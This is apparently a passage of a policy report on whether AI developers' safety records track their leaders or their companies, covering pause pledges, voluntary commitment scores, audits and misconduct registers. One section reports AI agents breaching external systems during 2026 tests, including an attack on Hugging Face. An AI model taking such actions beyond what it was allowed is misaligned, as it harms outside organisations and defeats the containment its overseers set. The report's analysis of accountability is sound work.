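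This evidence doesn't show the same conduct at two organizations. The complaints at OpenAI concern candour, while the dispute about Y Combinator, on Graham's account, concerns divided attention. The OpenAI complaints are also less independent than their number suggests, since Sutskever testified that much of his material came from Murati. If the complaints are accurate, they show consistent conduct by one leader at one company, which could reflect either the person or the company. They still matter for safety commitments, because directors can't enforce a promise if they don't know whether the company is keeping it.

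### Musk's companies

Musk's record covers more companies, and regulators have produced official findings and allegations at several of them.

| Company | Official action | Musk's answer, or what happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | The SEC accused him of fraud in 2018 over posts about taking the company private | He and Tesla paid $20 million each without admitting wrongdoing, and he gave up the chair; in 2023 a jury found him not liable to shareholders |
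| Tesla | The American labour board found in 2021 that one of his posts unlawfully threatened workers | An appeals court overturned the order to delete it in 2024 |
| SpaceX | The aviation regulator proposed fines of about $633,000 in 2024 for alleged breaches of launch licences | He called this overreach and said that SpaceX would sue |
| X (formerly Twitter) | The European Commission fined the company €120 million in 2025, partly over its paid verification marks | He rejected the finding |

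xAI has also had trouble with its safety commitments. In February 2025 it published a draft of its policy for managing severe risks and promised a final version within three months, but the final version appeared only in August. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a public safety report. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied to critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating after users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people without their consent. xAI then restricted the feature, and Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors.

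A personal explanation fits this record fairly well, because in each case Musk or his company resisted an outside rule or was slow to follow one. But anyone who runs several large companies for many years will collect some official findings. More than half of all companies break the law at some point, according to research that Moore and colleagues cite. If an ordinary leader ran four companies, each with a 50% chance of a violation, the chance of violations at two or more would be 69%. To show that Musk is unusual, a researcher would have to compare his companies with others of similar size in the same industries.

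X comes closest to a test because it was already a large company, then called Twitter, when Musk bought it in October 2022. Five months earlier, it had agreed to pay $150 million for using members' security details, such as phone numbers, to target advertising, in breach of a 2011 order. So the company had broken rules under other leaders. But the European fine partly concerns the verification marks that Musk decided to sell. The case gives some support to both explanations, and the two violations are too different to compare in size.

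xAI's rivals have also been late with safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation several weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI was slower than they were, but it was also a newer company trying to catch up, which gave it a reason to hurry under any leader.

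Musk's desire for control may come partly from experience. PayPal's board replaced him as chief executive in 2000 while he was travelling. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, he asked whether he could "just be ousted" if he built an enormous "robot army". Ousting him from SpaceX is now almost impossible, so there is almost no chance of the change of leader that would show how much of xAI's record is due to him.

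### The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders are the industry's closest equivalent to a group of movers. They left OpenAI to build a rival with a stronger emphasis on safety, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. If the personal explanation is right, Anthropic should be more reliable than OpenAI after the move, and OpenAI should be less reliable than it was before.

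Some evidence supports the first prediction. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, a few months before OpenAI published a comparable one. Anthropic also created its trust though nobody required it to. The second prediction is harder to check. While Anthropic's future founders worked there, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 because of possible misuse. After they left, OpenAI still tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

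The comparison also has the weakness of any study of people who choose where to move. These seven left together and founded a new company, so their traits and Anthropic's early culture are almost the same thing. Anthropic's market position may matter too, since a company known for safety can attract customers and employees who care about safety. In their prospectus, the founders similarly present devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage. If a reputation for unusual safety is profitable, a less scrupulous leader would also have a reason to protect it.

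The prospectus also warns that competition, rapid growth or the loss of senior people could draw Anthropic away from its mission and damage its culture. Companies list such risks partly for legal reasons, as Uber did. But the warning means that Anthropic's founders don't claim their presence is enough to prevent this.

### Promises that changed while the leader stayed

Amodei has run Anthropic from the start. Its 2023 policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed that pledge. Semafor reported that month that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on.

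OpenAI had made a similar change under Altman. In April 2025 it revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

If Amodei's character is the same in 2026 as it was in 2023, it can't by itself explain the change between those years. Neither can a company culture that stayed the same, so the change counts against the simplest version of both explanations. Competition did increase over that period, and both companies mention other developers' conduct in their new terms.

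Money is part of that pressure. Anthropic has committed itself to roughly 800 billion dollars of spending on computing, according to Mowshowitz, who also gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as 16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about

$$\frac{800}{4 \times 16.8} \approx 12 \text{ years of revenue}$$

A company with bills this large needs its revenue to keep growing, so a long pause would cost Anthropic far more now than in 2023. Anthropic also has new shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the proceeds of the listing and a concurrent private sale at about 117 billion dollars. The voting structure prevents these investors from outvoting Anthropic's leaders, but the company could still run short of money.

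Defenders of the personal explanation can reply that leaders decide how to respond to pressure. Amodei might have kept the pledge and accepted the consequences, and another leader might have dropped it sooner or without announcing it. Changing a promise openly is also different from breaking it in secret. If Anthropic had formally kept the pledge but ignored it when it applied, its record would look better until then, but outsiders would have been more badly misled.

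Leaders' statements about future sacrifices are weak evidence of which company would actually stop development. Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that slowing down for the good of humanity, against investors' interests, would be "not a hard decision". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will act alone in accepting evaluators inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Altman's statement sounds firmer, but it describes a hypothetical choice, while Anthropic's position sets the terms of an actual policy.

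### The same failure under different leaders

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached external computer systems during tests that should have kept them contained. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during wrongly configured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google had used the same contractor in their cases.

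Failures at four companies with different leaders and ownership suggest a shared cause. All four were testing increasingly capable models under competitive pressure, and a small mistake in setting up a test can do more damage when the model is better at finding it. The shared contractor resembles the "cellar" that Muzio and colleagues describe, in which each organization relies on another's work. If a contractor sets up a test badly for two clients, replacing either client's chief executive won't correct the setup.

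We can make the strength of this evidence clearer with some invented probabilities. Suppose that, on the industry explanation, every developer has an 80% chance of such an incident in a year. On the personal explanation, half of all leaders are careful and have a 20% chance, while the other half are careless and have an 80% chance, which makes 50% on average. If the four cases were independent, they would favour the industry explanation by a ratio of

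$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.5^4} \approx 6.6$$

If the contractor caused the incidents at both Meta and Google, they count as one case, and the ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.5^3} \approx 4.1$$

That would be useful evidence, but someone who already had strong reasons to believe the personal explanation need not abandon it. We would see the same incidents if all the leaders were careless, perhaps because cautious people seldom start companies in a race of this kind.

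As with other violations, we know only about the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so xAI's absence from the four doesn't show that its tests were safer.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies, like Wells Fargo, became more cautious after exposure while the same people were in charge, although nobody knows how long the caution will last.

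### What the White House scores can show

Comparing many companies on the same promises could help separate a shared pressure from differences between developers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the 16 companies that signed eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on risks.

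The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They then searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. A company received a point only if its own published material showed it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

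| Company | Score | Indicators met | Leader at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 25 | Co-founder |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 24 | Co-founder |
| Google | 76.7% | 23 | Hired |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 22 | Hired |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 20 | Hired |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 | Co-founder |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% | 16 | |
| Apple | 13.3% | 4 | Hired |

The range is wide, so pressure common to the whole industry can't explain everything. At the end of 2024, founders or co-founders ran eight of the 16 companies. Those eight scored about 56% on average and the other eight 51%, a gap of one and a half indicators. (The article prints Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its averages are correct only if the score is 50%, so 50% is used here.) With companies as varied as these, chance would often produce a larger gap, so the scores are not good evidence that either kind of leader does better.

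A company's place in the industry is a much better guide. The six companies that scored above the table's average belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Some of this gap comes from the commitments, which suit developers of large models better than companies that mainly build on other firms' work. The forum also publishes guidance that helps its members comply.

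Differences within the top group are too small to rank the companies' leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic are one indicator apart. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, or roughly seven for each company, so a slightly different reading of the promises could reverse the order. The study is therefore also a weak test of whether Anthropic's founders took safety with them, although it doesn't show a large gap in their favour. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met two of the hardest indicators, on sharing information with the government and on testing for every listed risk. Their shared history could explain the resemblance, but so could their near-exclusive focus on developing advanced AI.

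A more basic limit is that the scores measure what companies disclose. A company might protect its model weights well but publish nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, which may be one reason the average score for securing weights was only 17%. Another might publish an impressive policy that its staff ignore. The researchers also credited helpful steps even when a company did other things that undermined them. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies whose models don't generate images or sound still received the points for labelling such content.

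The study also omits xAI, which did not sign, so the developer with the most control in one person's hands has no score. Each company has only one score, from one date, so the results can't show whether conduct changed after a change of leader. They also show little about what the companies do when a promise becomes expensive, since publishing a report or joining a forum costs very little compared with delaying a profitable model.

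### Which facts separate the explanations

Anthropic removed its pause pledge, and OpenAI made a similar revision. Both changes are evidence against fixed traits and fixed cultures, and for pressure that grew over time. The test incidents support the same explanation, but because of the shared contractor they may amount to only three independent cases. xAI's delays suggest that developers under the same pressure still differ.

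Four of the five developers have had no lasting change of leader since 2020, so there is almost no way to distinguish the leader's influence from the company's. The change at Google DeepMind allows a comparison between Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu at the same company, but the few months since August are too short to make it. That comparison also can't show how DeepMind differs from OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither man has led another of these developers.

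Altman's five days away from OpenAI mainly show that its employees and investors wanted him back. A longer absence, or the departure of several of Anthropic's founders, would be much more informative. Even then, a researcher would need to know which commitments the company had kept beforehand even when doing so seriously hurt its interests. Most developers have only a handful of such cases.

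## Should AI safety records be kept on people or on companies?

To find out how an AI developer behaved when a promise became hard to keep, a forecaster has to piece together policy documents, press reports and court testimony. In other industries, registers record some of this information. Some track people from job to job, while others track companies through changes of staff. A list of penalties by company doesn't show who made the decisions, so forecasters can't use it to trace people who move between companies. A list by person can hide the company's part in those decisions.

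### Registers in other industries

| Tool | Follows | What it records | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrokerCheck (US) | People, with separate pages for firms | Jobs, customer disputes, discipline, some criminal and financial matters | Investors and firms that are hiring |
| Officer and director bars (US) | People | Orders that someone may not help to run a listed company | Boards and regulators |
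| Senior Managers and Certification Regime (UK) | People | Each senior manager's duties, and references from former employers | Regulators and financial firms |
| Violation Tracker (US) | Companies | Penalties, grouped by parent company | Researchers and journalists |
| Prosecutors' review of past misconduct (US) | Companies | Earlier criminal, civil and regulatory cases | Prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges |
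| Monitors (US) | Companies | Progress on reforms that a company has to make | Prosecutors and courts |

BrokerCheck keeps a broker's entry for ten years after the broker leaves the industry, and longer after certain convictions, regulatory penalties and lost customer cases, according to FINRA's *About BrokerCheck*. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), Qureshi and Sokobin, who both worked for FINRA, tested whether these entries predict harm to investors. They followed 181,133 brokers who first registered in 2000 or later, and counted a case of harm when a customer's complaint led to an award or a settlement above a minimum size. They ranked the brokers each year by the risk their entries implied. The top fifth accounted for 55.5% of the following year's cases, so its risk was almost three times the average.

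A warning about any one broker would still usually be wrong. When Qureshi and Sokobin flagged everyone with an above-average predicted risk, they caught 1,889 of the 2,656 cases, but they also raised 334,126 false alarms. The chance that a flagged broker would have a case in the next year was therefore

$$\frac{1{,}889}{1{,}889 + 334{,}126} \approx 0.56\%$$

compared with 0.26% for all the brokers in the study.

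Predictions improved when the researchers added the record of a broker's coworkers, which BrokerCheck did not display on the broker's page. The top fifth's share of cases rose to 58.9%, and false alarms fell slightly. Brokers who had once worked at a firm that regulators later expelled were also riskier. A person's record therefore seems to predict better when combined with information about employers. Qureshi and Sokobin treat the coworkers' record as a sign of the firm's compliance culture, but it includes harm from earlier jobs, so it may partly reflect whom the firm hires. The study also doesn't test whether BrokerCheck reduces harm.

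American courts can bar people they find unfit from serving as officers or directors of listed companies, and some people accept a bar when they settle with the SEC. A bar may add little protection, because executives whom regulators hold responsible for false accounts seldom get another such post anyway. It also doesn't cover private companies such as Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, accepted a ten-year bar in 2018. A barred executive could therefore run a privately owned AI developer.

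Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banking in 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the firm sets out in writing what that manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also ask for references covering the past six years before they appoint someone to a senior post. Most firms told one of the regulators in a 2020 review that the regime had improved behaviour, but they had little reason to say otherwise.

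Researchers can use Violation Tracker, a database run by the non-profit Good Jobs First, to test whether a company's past penalties predict new ones. Older research suggests that they do. But the database groups penalties under the current parent company, so when a company with a clean record buys an offender, the offender's past penalties are listed under the buyer.

US federal prosecutors consider a company's past misconduct when they decide whether to charge it. In 2022, the Department of Justice told them to give most weight to recent criminal cases and to misconduct involving the same personnel or management. This sensibly combines records on people and on companies, but it gives a company a reason to dismiss the people involved, whether or not they caused the misconduct.

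A monitor is an outsider, often a lawyer, who checks for a few years whether a company is making the reforms that a court ordered or the company promised in a settlement. Monitors can see much more than a database of penalties shows, but the public rarely gets to read their reports. In 2017 an American appeals court ruled that the monitor's report on the bank HSBC should stay sealed. It is also hard to judge whether monitors reduce misconduct, because prosecutors tend to impose them on companies with weak controls.

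### Ratings, audits and pledges for AI developers

The tools for tracking AI developers' safety records mostly assess companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine developers in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts scored them on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI received an F.

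Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout, so fixed traits of the leaders can't explain these changes. However, the grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, and xAI became part of SpaceX during that period.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a company's models perform. The four companies with the highest grades are also the four whose models are known to have reached outside computer systems during tests in 2026, so a forecaster who used the index to predict known incidents would have done badly. This doesn't mean that a good grade is a bad sign. Companies with more capable models have more opportunities for such accidents, and companies that share information get better grades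 and are also more likely to report accidents.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires annual outside audits of large AI developers, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first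 qualifies, whichever is later.

Auditors will check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer could make the audit easier to pass by promising less, but it would have to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audits and notices would show whether a company broke a promise or openly withdrew it.

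The fines are small. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, limits them to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in 3 million dollars about every 24 minutes. A developer may worry more about an audit summary that reports a broken promise, because it has to publish the summary. That version of the Act also bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars auditor fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

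The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the results may be impossible to compare between companies.

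The similar promises of 2023 came with no way to check them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on such promises within six months of making them, which for the accord would mean by the end of March 2027.

Anthropic has also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman has said OpenAI will match the pledge. An evaluator who is present when a company decides to release a model could record who raised a concern and who overruled it, which an annual audit might miss. These records would help separate a leader's influence from the company's, but only if evaluators can publish what they see without the company's permission. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

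### Are named executives responsible?

The Senate's version of the Illinois law puts duties and penalties on developers, not on named executives. The requirement closest to the British regime is that auditors assess how a developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. But only the lead auditor has to sign the audit report. The developer must also give the state the names of three contacts to receive inquiries.

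California's and New York's laws likewise penalize developers, and the European Union's AI Act fines providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and private citizens can't sue under it or New York's.

Federal law could still change this. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That duty would also fall on developers. Tam's *United States* reports that none of the bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory safety rules had become law by late November.

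Executives including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord by name, but on behalf of their companies, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, resigned on 12 November over an unrelated scandal and returned to his job 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's promise didn't lapse while he was gone, because it was the company's promise.

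Securities law can make executives personally liable. Before an American company lists its shares, its chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors must sign the registration statement, and investors can sue them over material misstatements in it. A false claim about safety in Anthropic's prospectus could therefore expose Amodei to a lawsuit. But the law is meant to protect investors, so it would not make him liable for an unsafe release that the company had described honestly.

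### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose that AI developers keep 60% of their costly safety commitments on average. One developer has kept 40%, and it has just hired a chief executive whose former company kept 80%. A simple forecast starts from the industry average and adjusts it for each record:

$$F = b + w_c\,(c - b) + w_l\,(l - b)$$

Here $b$ is the industry's rate, $c$ is the company's and $l$ is the rate at the leader's former company. The weights $w_c$ and $w_l$ express how much of each departure from the average we expect to continue. If the company's record gets a weight of 0.5 and the leader's gets 0.2, the forecast is

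$$60 + 0.5\,(40-60) + 0.2\,(80-60) = 54\%$$

If we reverse the weights, it is

$$60 + 0.2\,(40-60) + 0.5\,(80-60) = 66\%$$

Someone who favours the bad barrel explanation would therefore expect this developer to do worse than the industry, while someone who favours bad apples would expect it to do better from the same three records.

No AI data supply these weights, and studies of brokers and managers can't either, because they measure other conduct in other industries. Finding out which forecast was right would also take a lot of evidence. The forecasts differ by 12 percentage points, and with $n$ independent commitments the standard error of a rate near 60% is about $\sqrt{0.24/n}$, so the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 67 commitments.

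The leader's weight should probably be lower when it applies to the former company's whole record, as in this example, because much of that 80% may be due to the company's owners, controls or other managers. A record of the leader's own decisions there would deserve more weight, if anyone had kept one.

### What to record when people stay or leave

A useful register would therefore have an entry for each commitment that a company stood to lose something by keeping. The entry would give the commitment's exact wording and date, what the company stood to lose, and whether it kept the commitment, openly changed it or broke it. Each entry would be filed under the company but also name the people who had the power to decide. Which details matter most depends on who stays at the company and who leaves.

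While a founder stays at a company, one record covers both. For forecasting, the register should date every change in the pressures on the company, such as a stock-market listing, a new pay scheme, a rival's release or a change in voting rights. If the company keeps fewer promises after one of these changes, the founder's character is unlikely to be the whole reason. The register should also note disputes in which the board or senior staff overruled the founder, because these are the few occasions when the founder and the company can be told apart.

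When a founder leaves, the register should continue the company's record unbroken and mark the date of departure. It should date each violation by when it happened, because otherwise a successor who discloses an old one, as Khosrowshahi did at Uber, will seem to have caused it. It should also record who chose the successor, whether the founder keeps a board seat or a large share of the votes, and how many of the founder's appointees remain. Hassabis, for example, is still Google DeepMind's chair, so his influence may not have ended in August 2026. Observers who check after one, three and five years can then see whether conduct changes at once or only as the founder's appointees leave.

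A senior safety official's departure may reflect badly on the company, on the official or on neither, so a register needs to include the reason. According to FINRA, BrokerCheck publishes the reason when a broker resigns or loses a job after allegations such as fraud or a failure to supervise, but leaves out reasons that don't concern the protection of investors. An AI register could publish reasons that concern safety and leave out the rest. Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. A list of job changes without reasons would show his move but omit his concern about safety.

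For such an official, the register should also state whether the job included the power to delay a release, how often the company followed the official's advice, and whether it appointed a replacement with the same power. If the official can delay releases at the new company but could not at the old one, better conduct at the new company may be a match effect. The old company's later record matters just as much, because safety may get worse there after the official leaves.

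A new company founded by people who left another has no record of its own, so a forecaster has to start from the founders' records. The register should list what each founder was responsible for at the old company and which promises they helped to keep or break. It should treat founders who leave together as a group until some of them go elsewhere, because their separate effects can't be estimated before then. It should also give the old company a new comparison date, as it would have done for OpenAI when Anthropic's founders left.

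The law will also collect the least information about new companies. The Illinois audits apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a start-up could spend its formative years without an audit. A voluntary register could fill part of this gap if start-ups published dated safety commitments before they had much revenue to lose.

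### Fairness, small samples and departed leaders

Registers can harm people who have done nothing wrong. BrokerCheck includes some unproven allegations, and InvestmentNews' *Quantity does not equal quality* (2014), a trade-press opinion piece, complains that BrokerCheck treats brokers as guilty until proven innocent. Some of this harm is avoidable. Qureshi and Sokobin found that adding internal reviews and cases that regulators had closed or dismissed did not improve their predictions overall. An AI register could probably leave out dismissed complaints without becoming much less useful.

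It could also limit personal entries to people with real authority, let them add a reply, as BrokerCheck does, and remove most entries after ten years. Entries should describe broken commitments without calling them misconduct. Careful people may also refuse safety jobs at the worst companies if they have to share the blame for whatever happens there, so an entry should show who objected to a decision as well as who approved it.

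Small samples are harder to deal with. One common method is to give a record less weight when it contains few cases. If companies' true rates of keeping promises differ from the industry average $b$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a company has faced $n$ independent tests, the weight on its record is roughly

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b(1-b)/n}$$

With an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (also an invented figure), five tests justify a weight of about 0.3 and twenty tests about 0.65. If the company above had kept two promises out of five, its record alone would lower the forecast only from 60% to about 54%. Forecasts for most AI developers, and even more so for individual executives, should therefore stay close to the industry average for now. A register would still be worth starting, because details that nobody writes down at the time are hard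 to recover once there are enough cases to analyze.

A company may also use a personal record to clear its name, much as the companies that Moore and colleagues studied benefited from bringing in an outsider. If the register followed only people, a company could dismiss its leader and start again with a clean record, while the leader took the blame for rules, owners and colleagues that remained at the company. Keeping each entry on the company's record after the leader leaves would prevent this.

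Entries could still name the wrong person, such as a finance chief who has taken the blame for a founder. The Illinois law could help, because it will require large developers to give a quarterly summary of staff's safety disclosures to their officers and directors, except any whom a disclosure accuses. These summaries would show which leaders had received a warning and when. But they are internal, so outsiders will probably see them only if an investigation or lawsuit reveals them.
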